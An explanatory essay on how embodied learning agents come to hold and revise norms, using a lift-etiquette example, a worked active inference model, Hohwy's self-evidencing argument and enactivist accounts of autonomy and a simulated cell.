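# How embodied learning agents acquire and revise normative commitments

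## What it means to hold a norm and to change one

A norm is a standard by which an action can be correct or incorrect, rather than merely usual or unusual. People apply norms to spelling, driving, promises and table manners, and they pick up many of them without lessons. Psychologists and philosophers have long studied how this happens, and more recently so have theorists who build mathematical models of learning organisms and engineers who build robots. Anything that learns keeps changing, because its expectations about the world, its own body and other agents shift with experience. Some of those changes may amount to adopting or correcting a norm, while others are only changes of habit, and researchers in all these fields can find it very hard to tell the two apart from the outside.

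### Regularities, goals, norms and commitments

A regularity is a pattern in what happens. A goal is a state that a system works to bring about or maintain. A norm, as defined above, makes some actions mistakes. A normative commitment is a norm that an agent holds itself to, so that it treats its own departures from the norm as mistakes to correct. In ordinary human life these usually occur together, so it helps to look at cases where some are present without the others.

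A thermostat set to 20 degrees behaves in a regular way, turning the heating on whenever the reading falls below 20. It also has a goal, at least in a thin sense, because it will keep heating when a window is open. A norm also applies to it, since it can work well or badly. In the encyclopedia entry *Normativity*, the psychologists Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024) count cases like this as normative in a broad sense; their own example is a heart, or an artificial blood pump, that fulfils its function better or worse. But the thermostat does not hold itself to a norm. If its sensor ages and reads three degrees too high, the room settles at 17, but the device registers no gap between reading and setting, so the mistake exists only for the cold owner. If she turns the dial down to 18, the thermostat will work towards 18 exactly as it worked towards 20, without having registered anything wrong with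 the old setting.

*From regularity to normativity* (Tison, 2025), which tries to derive norms from prediction, uses the example of wildebeest that drink at the same watering hole. The herd's behavior is regular, and each animal has the goal of finding water. An animal that wanders off and finds another pool has done something unusual but not incorrect. If an animal walks to a hole that has dried up, it has missed its goal, which is not the same as breaking a norm.

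What would change that verdict depends on how a norm is defined. *From regularity to normativity* adopts the philosophers Westra and Andrews' definition of a "normative regularity" as a pattern of conformity that a community maintains socially, for instance through sanctions. If wildebeest drove stragglers back to the usual watering hole, the pattern might qualify. *Do Apes Have Social Norms?* instead describes a norm as a pattern of behaviour that group members feel they ought to follow. These definitions can give different results. Animals could conceivably punish stragglers without any of them having a sense of "ought", and a person can feel bound by a standard that nobody enforces. Normative commitment belongs with the second definition, since it concerns what departing from a standard means to the agent who does it.

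A newcomer to a city learns how far to stand from other people in a lift. The philosopher Erik Rietveld opens *Situated normativity* (2008) with this situation. People in a lift take up an appropriate distance at once and keep it without deliberating, yet they are distinguishing better from worse.

*On Doing Being a Stranger* (Hirschauer, 2005) is a sociological study of how strangers behave in lifts. Hirschauer's standard case is a closed cabin for six to ten people in a public building. He starts from what the sociologist Erving Goffman called civil inattention. Two strangers who pass on a pavement glance at each other, then lower their eyes, which shows that each has noticed the other and wants nothing from them. This takes about a second on the pavement but twenty in a lift, and the riders have to find somewhere to stand and somewhere to look for the whole of that time. In Hirschauer's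 account, "doing nothing" to one another is work, because riders cannot help following what happens around them and keep trying to detach themselves from it.

The newcomer cannot simply keep the distance from others that she learned at home. The magazine The Psychologist reported on a large international survey, led by Agnieszka Sorokowska, in which Romanians preferred the largest distance from strangers but one of the smallest, about 50 centimetres, from intimates. People in warmer countries tended to accept smaller distances from strangers. So the distances she learned at home may be wrong in the new country for some kinds of company and right for others.

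All four notions apply in the lift. Riders spread out across the cabin, which is a regularity. The newcomer wants to reach the sixth floor, which is a goal. A rider who presses up against the only other passenger has done something wrong, because she has broken a norm. If the newcomer notices that she is doing this and steps back because of it, she shows a normative commitment.

Schmidt and Rakoczy list features of norms in a narrower, social sense that fit the case well. A norm lasts beyond the moment and is more than a personal preference. It binds people without coercion, and they are able to act otherwise. It applies to anyone in the same circumstances, including newcomers. It also depends on context. For example, hitting someone is acceptable in a boxing match, and standing shoulder to shoulder is acceptable in a full lift.

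### Acquiring, revising and justifying a norm

An agent has acquired a norm when it treats departures from the standard as errors. A newcomer who stands where everyone else stands in a lift has not necessarily done so, because she may simply have found the space that was left. Her reaction to a departure is better evidence. In *Inviting complementary perspectives on situated normativity in everyday life*, Klaassen, Rietveld and Topal (2009) take up Wittgenstein's notion of "directed discontent", which he illustrates with an architect who looks at a door, feels that something is off, and corrects the design on the spot. They argue that the same sort of reaction guides everyday dealings between people. In the lift, the newcomer would feel slightly uneasy and step back without reasoning about it.

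Unease is ambiguous evidence of a norm, though. A person who merely dislikes crowds also feels uneasy and steps back, but she has only a goal. It would be stronger evidence if the newcomer moved away even when she wanted to stand close, say to be next to the buttons. It would also help if she winced when one stranger crowded another, but felt no such unease when the cabin was packed. These reactions would follow the standard where it differs from her own comfort.

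An agent revises a norm when it changes the norm because something counted against the old one. The agent must have been responding to that consideration, and would not have changed the norm without it. It is not enough that a good reason existed at the time, or that the new norm is an improvement. One would also expect the agent to judge its past conduct by the new norm. For example, someone who has revised how much distance she keeps from others regards the distance she kept last month as a mistake, even if an innocent one.

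Justification is the capacity to give reasons for a norm or respond to them. If someone asks the newcomer why she stands so far from the man by the door, she might answer that he walks with a stick and needs room to turn. If someone points out that he is getting out at the top floor and would rather have the rail, she can concede the point and move. Conceding is probably better evidence of this capacity than giving a reason, since people are good at producing reasons afterwards that had no part in what they did.

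Someone can hold a norm without being able to justify it. Klaassen and colleagues quote Wittgenstein on the search for the right word. He rejects one candidate after another until a word satisfies him, and then adds, "Sometimes I can say why." He is applying a standard even when he cannot say why. Someone can also revise a norm without putting the change into words. For example, a rider who has bumped into enough people may come to treat the distance she used to keep as wrong.

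### One change of distance, several explanations

An agent's standards can change through revision or drift. In drift, nothing in the agent treats the change as a correction. An agent can also give in to pressure without any change in its standards.

Preferred distances between people changed during the pandemic, which provides a real case for trying this out. In *COVID-19 and social distancing*, Croy, Heller and colleagues (2024) compared a survey from two years before the pandemic with one from May and June 2021, nearly 14,000 cases in all, and found that preferred distances had grown by 54 per cent. Suppose the newcomer, by now settled in the city, used to stand half a metre from the next rider and now stands about 77 centimetres away. This change could have come about in any of three ways.

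In one of them, the lifts were nearly empty for months. She had more room ride after ride, and the distance that felt normal to her gradually grew. This change counts as drift because half a metre never struck her as wrong, and if anyone asked, she would say that she had always stood like this.

In another case, the building posts a guard in the lobby who shouts at anyone standing too close. She thinks this is absurd but yields to the pressure and keeps her distance while he is on duty. *From regularity to normativity* gives a cruder example, a school bully who expects other children to hand over their lunch money and hits those who refuse. The children regularly pay, but nobody would say that a child who keeps the money has made a mistake.

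The last history is a case of revision. She learned that infection passes easily between people at close quarters, and concluded from this that half a metre put the other riders at risk. She now regards her old distance as an error.

A ceiling camera would record the same extra 27 centimetres in all three cases. To tell the histories apart, one has to change the circumstances and see how each rider responds. If the guard goes home, the rider who yielded stands closer again. If the claim about infection turns out to be false, the rider who revised has lost her reason for keeping the extra distance and ought to reconsider. The same news would not move the rider who drifted, but she would return to her old distance if the lifts gradually became more crowded over a few months.

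Real people's motives are harder to separate. Croy and colleagues discuss their result in terms of both prosocial and self-protective motives. A rider who keeps away only to avoid falling ill has found a new means to a goal she already had, and need not have changed any norm. Pressure can also lead a rider to revise a norm, if the shouting makes her notice that she frightens people when she gets close.

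The boundary between drift and revision is even harder to draw for conventions. *From regularity to normativity* describes a group whose members always take one path to a source of food. If more and more of them start to use another path, the others come to expect this, and their disapproval fades and eventually stops. This looks like drift, but one could object that with a convention, what other people do is itself a reason. People keep a certain distance in a lift partly to fit in with the other riders, so a change in the riders' habits is a reason against keeping the old distance. The objection is fair, but drift and revision still differ. An agent has revised its standard if it takes the new practice as showing that the old one no longer serves its purpose, but not if its expectations just shift with the average.

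### Agents, their models, and two theories

An embodied learning agent senses and acts through a body, its actions affect what it senses next, and it changes with experience. Animals, people and some robots qualify. Much of the theory describes what such an agent has learned as a generative model, which is a probability distribution over observations and their hidden causes. The agent uses this model to predict and to act.

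In the lift, the observations include a shoulder brushing the newcomer's or a neighbour stiffening. The hidden causes include the neighbour's discomfort and the custom of the building. The newcomer's model assigns a probability to every combination of observations and hidden causes. She can use it to predict what she will observe if she moves closer, or to infer from the stiffening that she has come too close. The theorist uses this probability distribution to describe her expectations, without supposing that she does sums in her head.

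The model is distinct from what modellers call the generative process, the process in the world that produces the observations. Here that process consists of the actual riders, the cabin and her body. The two can differ. She may infer that the man beside her edged away because she was too close, when his floor was next. She may have forgotten that she is wearing a rucksack, and so underestimate by ten centimetres how far she extends behind her. Learning changes the model, but she has to act to change the process, for instance by taking the rucksack off. She can never compare the two directly, because she has only the observations.

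Active inference, which grew out of the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is a theory and modelling method in which perception, learning and action all serve to fit an agent's observations and its generative model to each other. When the two disagree, the agent can change its model or act to change what it observes. If the newcomer expects strangers to stand an arm's length apart and finds one at her elbow, she can learn that people here stand closer, or she can step away. Which she does depends on precision, the confidence given to the prediction and to the incoming signal. The model also gives high probability to the conditions an organism needs. *From regularity to normativity* gives the example of a fish, whose model predicts that it is in water. Agents that plan rank courses of action by a score called expected free energy. Theorists have applied these ideas to the brain, to whole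 organisms and, in works such as *Regimes of Expectations* (2019), to social conformity. The theory is unusual, and relevant to norms, because the same prediction can serve as both a belief and a desire. The newcomer forecasts that people will stand an arm's length apart, and she also acts to make that true. It is much less clear whether the prediction is also a standard that she can get wrong.

Enactivism, which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch named in 1991, holds that cognition is the activity by which a living or self-sustaining agent regulates its interactions with its surroundings. Enactivists trace norms to a living thing's need to keep itself going (autonomy) and its capacity to notice and avert what would end it (adaptivity). A bacterium drifting into acid is in trouble by a standard that no designer gave it, whereas a thermostat's only standard is its owner's. Enactivists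 have more difficulty explaining why it is wrong to stand too close to a stranger in a lift. Doing so rarely threatens anyone's survival, so they need a further account of how a standard rooted in staying alive could lead to one about personal space.

On either theory, an agent's standards are tied to things that experience keeps changing. Schmidt and Rakoczy hold that a norm has force only if it is possible to act otherwise, and a standard that changes with every action fails this condition. If a rider's sense of the right distance resets at every moment to wherever she happens to be standing, she can never stand too close. If, instead, her standard stays at half a metre whatever she learns about infection or local custom, she can break it but has no way to correct it. The question is whether an agent that never stops learning can have standards that it can both break and revise.

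## How active inference puts a "should" into a model

Theorists often call active inference normative, but they do not always mean that an agent holds norms. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a normative principle, and *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (August 2026) still presents it as a normative account of perception and action. In this literature the word usually means that a theory specifies some quantity and treats behaviour as minimising it. A theory of soap films does the same, since a film on a wire loop settles into the shape with the least area, but nobody thinks the film is living up to a standard. A model small enough to work through by hand can help show whether active inference contains a standard that belongs to the agent.

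### The parts of a small model

A discrete model has a finite number of hidden states and runs in time steps. Suppose the newcomer steps into a lift with a few other riders and cares only whether they are at ease. Da Costa and colleagues build discrete models from tables of probabilities, which modellers label with letters.

The likelihood, A, gives the probability P(o | s) of each observation o given each hidden state s. Here, o is how the riders look to the newcomer and s is how they really feel. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume she reads them without error, so riders at ease always look at ease and uneasy riders always look uneasy.

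The transitions, B, are a set of tables, one per action, that hold the probability of each next state given the present state. The other riders will be at ease with probability 0.3 if the newcomer stands near them and 0.8 if she stands apart. For simplicity, these probabilities do not depend on the riders' mood when she came in. D holds her initial beliefs about that mood, which are even odds.

Prior preferences, usually labelled C, are also probabilities, and they are high for the observations she acts to bring about. Here ease gets 0.9 and unease gets 0.1. These numbers do not describe what she thinks will follow from either action. *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* uses the same kinds of table for a quite different task, in which a subject searches a small maze for a reward. Its model has four transition tables, one for each possible move, and its preferences give a higher probability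 to finding the reward than to ending up in an empty arm.

Modellers call a course of action a policy and write it as π. A policy can be a long sequence of actions, but the newcomer's is a single step, either standing near or standing apart.

### Perception and variational free energy

Active inference uses two free energies. Variational free energy concerns observations the agent has already made, and expected free energy concerns observations that a policy might lead to.

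Perception is trivial for someone who reads faces without error, so suppose for a moment that faces are harder to read. A rider at ease looks relaxed nine times in ten, while an uneasy rider looks relaxed three times in ten, because some people hide their unease. The newcomer starts with even odds that the riders are at ease, then sees a relaxed face. Her model gave that observation a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, of which riders at ease contribute 0.45. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, divides 0.45 by 0.6 to give a new probability of 0.75 that the riders are at ease.

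The surprise of an observation is −ln P(o), the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. An observation with a probability of 1 has zero surprise and an improbable one has high surprise, whether or not anyone feels surprised. The relaxed face has a probability of 0.6, so its surprise is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51 nats. A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms.

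With two hidden states, anyone can do this sum. In a realistic model, P(o) is a sum over so many combinations of states and policies that nobody can compute it. The agent can instead hold an approximate belief, Q(s), and adjust it to lower the variational free energy, F:

F = Σ Q(s) [ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s)]

The sign Σ means a sum over the hidden states. P(o, s) is the generative model itself, which Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*, write as the likelihood P(o | s) times the prior P(s). Some rearranging gives the same quantity in a more revealing form:

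F = KL[Q(s) || P(s | o)] − ln P(o)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and never negative, so F is never lower than the surprise. Theorists therefore call F an upper bound on surprise.

If the newcomer ignored the relaxed face and kept her even odds, F would be about 0.65 nats, which is 0.14 above the surprise. If she moves to 0.75, the divergence falls to zero and F falls to 0.51. She cannot lower F further by changing her mind, because the rest is the surprise of the face itself, which only a different observation would change. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats perception as reducing the divergence and action as changing the surprise.

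Someone who sees the relaxed face and stays at even odds has weighed the evidence badly, so there is already a standard for belief here. It has no bearing yet on where the newcomer ought to stand.

### Expected free energy and the choice in the lift

She has to choose a place before she knows how the others will take it. She can score each policy by its expected free energy, G. Leaving aside any uncertainty about the likelihood itself, the definition that Da Costa and colleagues give is

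G(π) = KL[Q(s | π) || P(s)] + Σ Q(s | π) H[P(o | s)]

Q(s | π) is how she expects the riders to feel if she follows policy π, and P(s) is now the distribution she prefers. The divergence between the two is the policy's risk. H is entropy, which measures how uncertain she would be about her next observation if she knew the riders' state, and its average is the policy's ambiguity. Versions of the formula differ. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* measures risk over observations instead of states, which gives the same result for a newcomer who judges the others' feelings without error. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* (2025) adds a term that favours policies from which the agent can learn.

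In the error-free lift the ambiguity is zero, because each state can look only one way. That leaves the risks:

Near: 0.3 ln(0.3 / 0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7 / 0.1) ≈ 1.03 nats

Apart: 0.8 ln(0.8 / 0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.1) ≈ 0.04 nats

A softmax function uses these scores to give each policy a probability proportional to exp(−γG), where γ is the precision of the choice. The newcomer stands apart 50 per cent of the time when γ is 0, about 73 per cent when it is 1, and about 98 per cent when it is 4. Da Costa and colleagues link this precision to the firing of dopamine neurons.

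According to *Learning Generative State Space Models for Active Inference*, the only self-consistent belief an agent can have about its own policies is that it will follow those that minimise expected free energy. So the 73 per cent from the softmax is both the probability that the newcomer will stand apart and the probability she herself assigns to doing so.

Ambiguity matters once faces are hard to read. With the figures for hidden unease given above, and with preferences about the riders' ease itself, standing near has an ambiguity of about 0.53 nats and standing apart about 0.38, because uneasy riders are harder to read and there are more of them if she stands near. She would now stand apart about 76 per cent of the time, partly because she could then more easily tell how the others felt.

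### Where the "should" lies

Suppose another rider likes to unsettle strangers. He has the same likelihood, transitions and initial beliefs as the newcomer, so he reads faces as well as she does and knows that people are usually at ease if he stands apart. But his preferences are reversed, with 0.9 for unease. For him, standing near has a risk of about 0.15 nats and standing apart about 1.36, so he stands near 77 per cent of the time. Nothing he could learn about lifts would show him that his preferences are backwards, so whatever "should" the model contains lies in the preferences.

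These preferences are written as predictions. Da Costa and colleagues describe a preference as something that an agent believes it is likely to work towards, and they compare this to an optimism bias. The same symbol, P(s), stands for a prior belief in the formula for F and a preferred distribution in the formula for G. Because beliefs and preferences are both expressed as probabilities, the newcomer can add up, in nats, how far a policy would leave her from what she wants and how uncertain it would leave her, without a separate scale of reward.

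Expressing preferences as predictions can make the model penalise a better outcome. Suppose there is a third place in the lift, by the doors, where the others are certain to be at ease. Its risk is ln(1 / 0.9), or about 0.11 nats, which is worse than the 0.04 for standing apart. The model ranks certain ease below an 80 per cent chance of it because 80 per cent is closer to the 90 that she "predicts". But someone who thinks she ought to leave strangers at ease wouldn't think she had fallen short if all of them were. A modeller can avoid this problem by raising the preference to 0.99, which gives the place by the doors a much lower risk than standing apart. But then the modeller is tuning the number until the behaviour looks right, rather than using it as a forecast.

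The shared unit can also obscure the fact that the model gives the same event two different probabilities. If the newcomer stands near, she forecasts unease with probability 0.7, so its surprise is only 0.36 nats. Measured against her preferences, the same unease has a surprise of 2.30 nats. She needs both probabilities to register that she is standing in the wrong place. If she used her preferences as forecasts, she would believe that people were at ease while she pressed up against them. If she instead based her preferences on her forecasts, she would want whatever she expected to happen.

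The model therefore ranks some choices above others, but it is less clear that any of them counts as a mistake. The newcomer stands near about 27 per cent of the time, which is worse by her own score, but the softmax produces these choices as part of its normal working. An observer who saw her there could also say that she had different preferences all along, rather than that she had made an error. According to the complete class theorem, a general result in statistics, any pattern of behaviour is optimal under some set of beliefs and preferences. To say that the newcomer has gone wrong, one needs an independent reason to hold her to the 0.9. Here a modeller chose that number, but that explanation isn't available for an animal.

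### Hohwy's argument from existence

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy thinks that an organism has a standard to meet because it exists. He bases this on the free energy principle, the claim that any system that keeps itself in characteristic states can be described as minimising variational free energy.

Hohwy starts from a puzzle about error. Suppose a system responds to dogs with the inference "dog", and one day responds to a sheep in the same way. This looks like an error, but the system's category may have been dog-or-sheep all along, which would make the response correct. A description of the system's causes and effects cannot settle the matter, because both interpretations fit it. A teacher who labels the examples does not help much, because the system's standard of correctness then comes from the teacher, whose own standard still has to be explained. Hohwy wants a standard that comes from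 the system's own resources.

Hohwy's first premise is about what it means for a self-organising system to exist. A living organism keeps returning to a small set of states, whereas a dead one disperses and its matter ends up in many states it never occupied in life. Hohwy describes the living system's states with a probability distribution that is high for the states it keeps returning to and low for the rest, which he counts as the system's model. States outside the set are improbable under the model, and so have high surprise. A system that goes on existing therefore keeps its surprise low on average, and in changeable surroundings it has to act to do so.

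The next premise comes from statistics, where the probability of some observations under a model is called the evidence for that model. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the same probability, so a system that keeps its surprise low is gathering evidence for its own model. Hohwy calls this self-evidencing. Hohwy's *The self-evidencing agent* has a chapter on the route from existence to free energy and self-evidencing.

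The system cannot compute its surprise directly, but it can lower its free energy, which brings its approximate belief closer to the one Bayes' rule would give. For Hohwy, Bayes' rule is a model case of a norm. It prescribes how much weight to give new evidence and prior belief, and anyone who gives too much to either will draw false conclusions. He concludes that a system that exists approximates a norm and can do better or worse by it. If exact inference from the system's own observations would have given "sheep" and the system concluded "dog", it made an error, whatever any observer thinks. Its staying in existence can be described both as what it would do, given its causal make-up, and as what it should do.

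One might object that "minimise free energy" is itself a rule, and that the system could misapply it just as it could misapply "dog". Hohwy replies that following this rule is the same thing as existing, so the system needs no further rule.

The identity between low surprise and high evidence is mathematical and hard to dispute. The premise about existence is conceptual analysis, as Hohwy insists, and he offers no experiments to support it. Da Costa and colleagues similarly distinguish active inference as a principle from active inference as a hypothesis about what brains do. Evidence that neurons carry prediction errors would bear on that hypothesis but not on Hohwy's premise.

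The appeal to Bayes' rule is more open to doubt. Bayes' rule governs the step from prior to posterior but does not determine which prior, or which categories, to start with. Hohwy allows that an odd category such as dog-or-sheep could survive if it helped to keep free energy low, so part of the original puzzle remains. The norm he arrives at is also a norm of inference. It can explain how a rider who overlooks a neighbour's stiffening is mistaken about the neighbour, but to explain how she could be wrong to stand there, he has to appeal to the states she expects to occupy because of the kind of system she is. That works well for body temperature, but with personal space he faces the same difficulty as the enactivists.

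### Pebbles and pendulums

If existing is enough to bring a norm with it, a great many things have norms. *As One and Many* (2025) states the free energy principle for any system with a stable boundary, which theorists formalise as a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which all influence between the system and its surroundings passes. (Older versions also require a steady state, which some newer ones drop.)

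Van Es and Kirchhoff (2021) point out in *Between pebbles and organisms* that a pebble has such a boundary. One can treat its surface molecules as the states through which the surroundings affect it, the molecules next to them as the states through which it affects the surroundings, and the rest as internal. Heat and pressure come in, and heat goes out. By the reasoning above, one can then describe the pebble as minimising free energy, and so as gathering evidence for its own existence. The pebble would then have a standard of its own, which it would fail to meet if the sea ground it to sand.

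Hohwy could answer that his argument concerns self-organising systems, and that a pebble does nothing to remain a pebble. Pendulums are a harder case for him because they can organise themselves. Kirchhoff and colleagues describe two that hang from the same movable beam. Each pendulum moves the other slightly through the beam, and in time they fall into step, which they never do if the beam is clamped. The beam is the Markov blanket between them, and once they swing together, one could work out the state of either from the state of the other. In this thin sense each pendulum is a model of the other, and the pair engage in what Kirchhoff and colleagues call "mere active inference". Yet it would be very strange to say that a pendulum which is out of step has made a mistake.

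Karl Friston accepts that the principle describes systems as if they were making inferences. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, he compares such descriptions to an astronomer's treatment of the moon as a sphere, which involves no approximation at the scale of its orbit, although anyone landing there needs to know about the craters. This is a reasonable defence of the description's accuracy, but it doesn't distinguish brains from pendulums. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* (Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld, 2018) concludes that "inference" in the sense of the free energy principle is too weak to support the traditional view of perception as hypothesis-testing. A similar worry applies to Hohwy's norm, because a system that only behaves as if it were following Bayes' rule may also only behave as if it were getting things wrong.

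### Adaptive active inference and autonomy

Kirchhoff and colleagues reply by distinguishing mere active inference from adaptive active inference. A pendulum's next movement depends only on its present state and the push of the beam. An organism can model how different actions would lead to different futures and select the action with the lowest expected free energy. Their example is a creature on a riverbank that cannot swim. It cannot observe the consequences of jumping in unless it jumps, so it has to infer them beforehand. It stays away from the edge because creatures of its kind do not expect to find themselves in water. To do anything comparable, a pendulum would have to be able to jump from beam to beam, searching for one whose tiny movements showed that another pendulum was there.

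The newcomer uses adaptive active inference when she compares 1.03 with 0.04. This sets her apart from the pendulum, and the difference matters for norms because Schmidt and Rakoczy's condition that people must be able to act otherwise makes no sense for a system with only one thing it can do next.

But a few lines of computer code can also compare 1.03 with 0.04 and pick the smaller number. The code looks ahead as far as the newcomer does, but its standard comes from someone else, as the thermostat's does. Kirchhoff and colleagues also ascribe an uncomfortable goal to adaptive systems, which is to become like the pendulums, in a world so predictable that there is no doubt about what to do. They mention the sea squirt, which is said to eat its own brain once it has attached itself to a suitable spot. They suggest that humans don't reach this state because other people keep confounding their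 predictions. If we judged a life by how low it kept surprise, the sea squirt would have done better than the newcomer, who keeps getting into lifts with strangers whose behaviour is hard to predict.

Van Es and Kirchhoff treat the capacity to adjust how one interacts with one's surroundings as only one feature of living systems, and trace it to autonomy. In the enactivist sense, a system is autonomous if it is a network of processes that sustain one another and would break down without one another. In a cell, metabolism produces the membrane, the membrane lets the cell control what enters and leaves, and this exchange feeds the metabolism. They contrast this with the processes that shape a pebble. Flowing water moves the pebble, and the movement grinds it against other stones, but the grinding does not keep the water flowing. Because these processes do not all sustain one another, the pebble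 is not autonomous.

They prefer this test to one based on how varied a system's internal states are, since a large enough shingle beach might be as varied as a bacterium. The test also supplies something the computer code lacked, because a cell disintegrates if it stops controlling what passes through its membrane, whereas a bad choice does not harm the code.

They are less successful at expressing autonomy in the mathematics of free energy. They try to model it as a network of Markov blankets that strongly influence one another. But mutual influence can disrupt as well as support, and one process can sustain another without direct support in return. Their model also implies that if any process stopped, all the others would eventually stop too, although real organisms can often lose one process and carry on. They claim only that the free energy principle can reproduce a limited version of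 autonomy. The distinction between the cell and the pebble therefore still depends on an idea from enactivism that the free energy principle has not supplied.

### A mistake, or the end of the system

Hohwy's claim that following the rule is the same as existing has a drawback. A system that breaks the rule altogether no longer exists, so nothing is left that could have made a mistake. The creature that falls into the river and drowns has completely failed to minimise free energy. An onlooker may say that it should have kept away from the bank, but the creature can no longer correct its behaviour.

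Hohwy avoids this conclusion by applying the norm to the long run. Free energy has to stay low on average but can rise for a while, so a system can make an error, such as mistaking a sheep for a dog, and still survive. But errors and rises in free energy do not always coincide. The newcomer meets many surprises on her first ride in a foreign city, and she has done nothing wrong by being surprised. The rider who likes to unsettle strangers breaks the norm of the lift, yet he has very little surprise to reduce because they shrink from him just as he expects and prefers.

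A system can also bring its free energy back down without correcting a mistake, as two pendulums do when they return to step after someone knocks one of them. Suppose the newcomer takes the 27 per cent option, stands near the other riders, and sees that they are uneasy. At the next step she scores both places again, gets 1.03 and 0.04 as before, and has a 73 per cent chance of moving away. Her chance would be the same if the riders were all smiling, because her forecasts in this model do not depend on their present mood. If she steps back, she is therefore not responding to their unease, even though she appears to have noticed her mistake.

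A modeller could easily repair this by making the transitions depend on how the riders feel now. Her step back would then respond to their unease, but it would still respond to the state of the lift without assessing her earlier choice. For her to have a normative commitment, the model would need to track what she did and compare it with the standard. For her to revise the norm, the modeller would also have to let her learn her preferences, because otherwise nothing that happens in this lift can change the 0.9.

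## Norms that arise from self-maintenance and habit

The newcomer's model contained a standard only because a modeller gave ease a probability of 0.9. Enactivists look for standards that nobody has to put in, starting from how a living thing maintains itself. Most of their examples are far simpler than a passenger in a lift.

### From self-maintenance to better and worse

Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) trace the enactive idea of autonomy to the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, developed by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, though they think later work may have departed from it. A cell's molecules are replaced over time, but the network of processes that sustain one another persists, and events can help or harm that network.

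The network is also precarious, meaning it would run down if the cell stopped rebuilding it. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013) takes from the philosopher Hans Jonas the idea that purpose in nature begins with this precariousness, because a living thing has to act to keep existing.

The enactive view differs from an evolutionary account, whose best-known defender is the philosopher Ruth Millikan. On her view, an organ malfunctions when it stops working in the way for which natural selection favoured it. On the enactive view, the standard comes from how the organism is organised now, so starving would be bad even for a bacterium that chemists had assembled from scratch and that had no ancestors.

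Precariousness alone gives a crude standard, since a system either holds together or falls apart. *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005) therefore adds adaptivity, a system's capacity "to regulate its states and its relation to the environment" when it gets close enough to the boundary of viability. Such a system distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the boundary from those that lead away from it, and turns the first kind into the second.

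A bacterium swimming in a sugar gradient illustrates each part of this definition. The boundary is the point at which it can no longer take in enough sugar to rebuild itself. *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs, broken up by tumbles that point it in a random direction. It tends to keep running if the sugar has been getting stronger and to tumble if it has been getting weaker. It does this by comparing the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago, without needing a map of the sugar. At the same low concentration, a bacterium heading up the gradient can therefore carry on, while one heading down needs to correct its course.

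A current might also carry a bacterium into water richer in nutrients, which would benefit the bacterium without it having done anything. Enactivists say such a case lacks interactional asymmetry. An agent and its surroundings always affect each other, but the agent also actively adjusts how they do so, as the bacterium does when it tumbles. McGann (2014), in *Situated Agency*, discusses an influential analysis by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde that makes interactional asymmetry one of three requirements for agency. The others are individuality, which autonomy is meant to supply, and normativity.

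### A simulated cell that can fail and recover

Hohwy's norm had the awkward consequence that a system which broke it altogether no longer existed. Barandiaran and Egbert wanted room for failures that an organism can survive, and they built a simulated cell to find it. The cell contains a catalyst, A, which stands for its whole metabolism and makes more of itself out of food, F. The catalyst also decays. Its concentration changes at the rate

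d[A]/dt = −0.075[A]³ + 0.5[F][A]² − [A]

The first term represents the catalyst-producing reaction running in reverse, which stops growth from continuing forever. The middle term represents the production of new catalyst, and the last represents decay.

Suppose the cell has a catalyst concentration of 5 and sits where the food concentration is 1.0. The formula gives a rate of about −1.9, so the cell is alive but declining, and it will die if the food stays at 1.0. If it moves to where the food concentration is 1.4, the rate becomes about +3.1 and the catalyst climbs to a stable level of 7.57. At that food concentration, a cell recovers if its catalyst level is above about 1.76 and otherwise dies. If food stays below about 1.1, the cell dies at any catalyst level.

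Barandiaran and Egbert divide a cell's possible states into three regions. In the viable region, the cell will survive if its surroundings stay the same. In the precarious region, it will die unless conditions change. In the terminal region, it cannot recover, because food can enter a cell only at a limited rate. For every point in the precarious region, they calculate the smallest steady increase in food that would make the cell viable again, and they call the resulting map the normative field. A cell with little catalyst and little food needs a large increase, while one with plenty of catalyst in reserve needs a small one, so the standard is a matter of degree.

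Next they let the cell swim. It runs and tumbles as *E. coli* does, with some random error in how it senses food. They count its behaviour as following the norm when its effect on food correlates positively with the normative field. They show three cells that start at different distances from the richest food. One makes mistakes but survives. It starts in the precarious region, heads towards viability, turns the wrong way for a while, recovers, leaves the viable region again and then returns to stay. Another eventually swims in the right direction, but too slowly, and dies. On this definition it was following its norm as it died, which seems right, since we can do what we ought to do and still fail.

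The cell succeeds only because more food is always good for it in this model, so it can follow its norm by tracking food alone. Its swimming does not depend on its catalyst, so it swims the same way whether it is starving or thriving. Barandiaran and Egbert say that such a system follows its norms blindly. They also concede that the cell is not an agent, because one reaction is not enough to make an individual and because the cell's surroundings entirely drive its movement.

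Barandiaran and Egbert suggest making the cell's swimming depend on its own catalyst. If the original cell met a substance that set off its food sensor but could not feed it, it would swim towards the substance and starve there. A cell that steered by its metabolism would begin to tumble as its catalyst level fell, and might get away. This is biologically realistic, since they cite experiments in which many species of bacteria steer partly by their metabolism.

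### Habits that keep themselves going

Enactivists extend the account from metabolism to habits to cover behaviour that metabolism does little to explain, such as how people stand in lifts. They argue that habits can sustain themselves and one another, much as chemical processes do in a cell. For example, a violinist's daily practice keeps her good enough for her quartet, and rehearsing with the quartet keeps her practising. Stopping for a month would not harm her body, but it would be bad for her way of life because it would put this arrangement at risk. Enactivists use the term "sensorimotor autonomy" for the self-maintenance of such a network of habits, each of which links what an agent senses to what it does.

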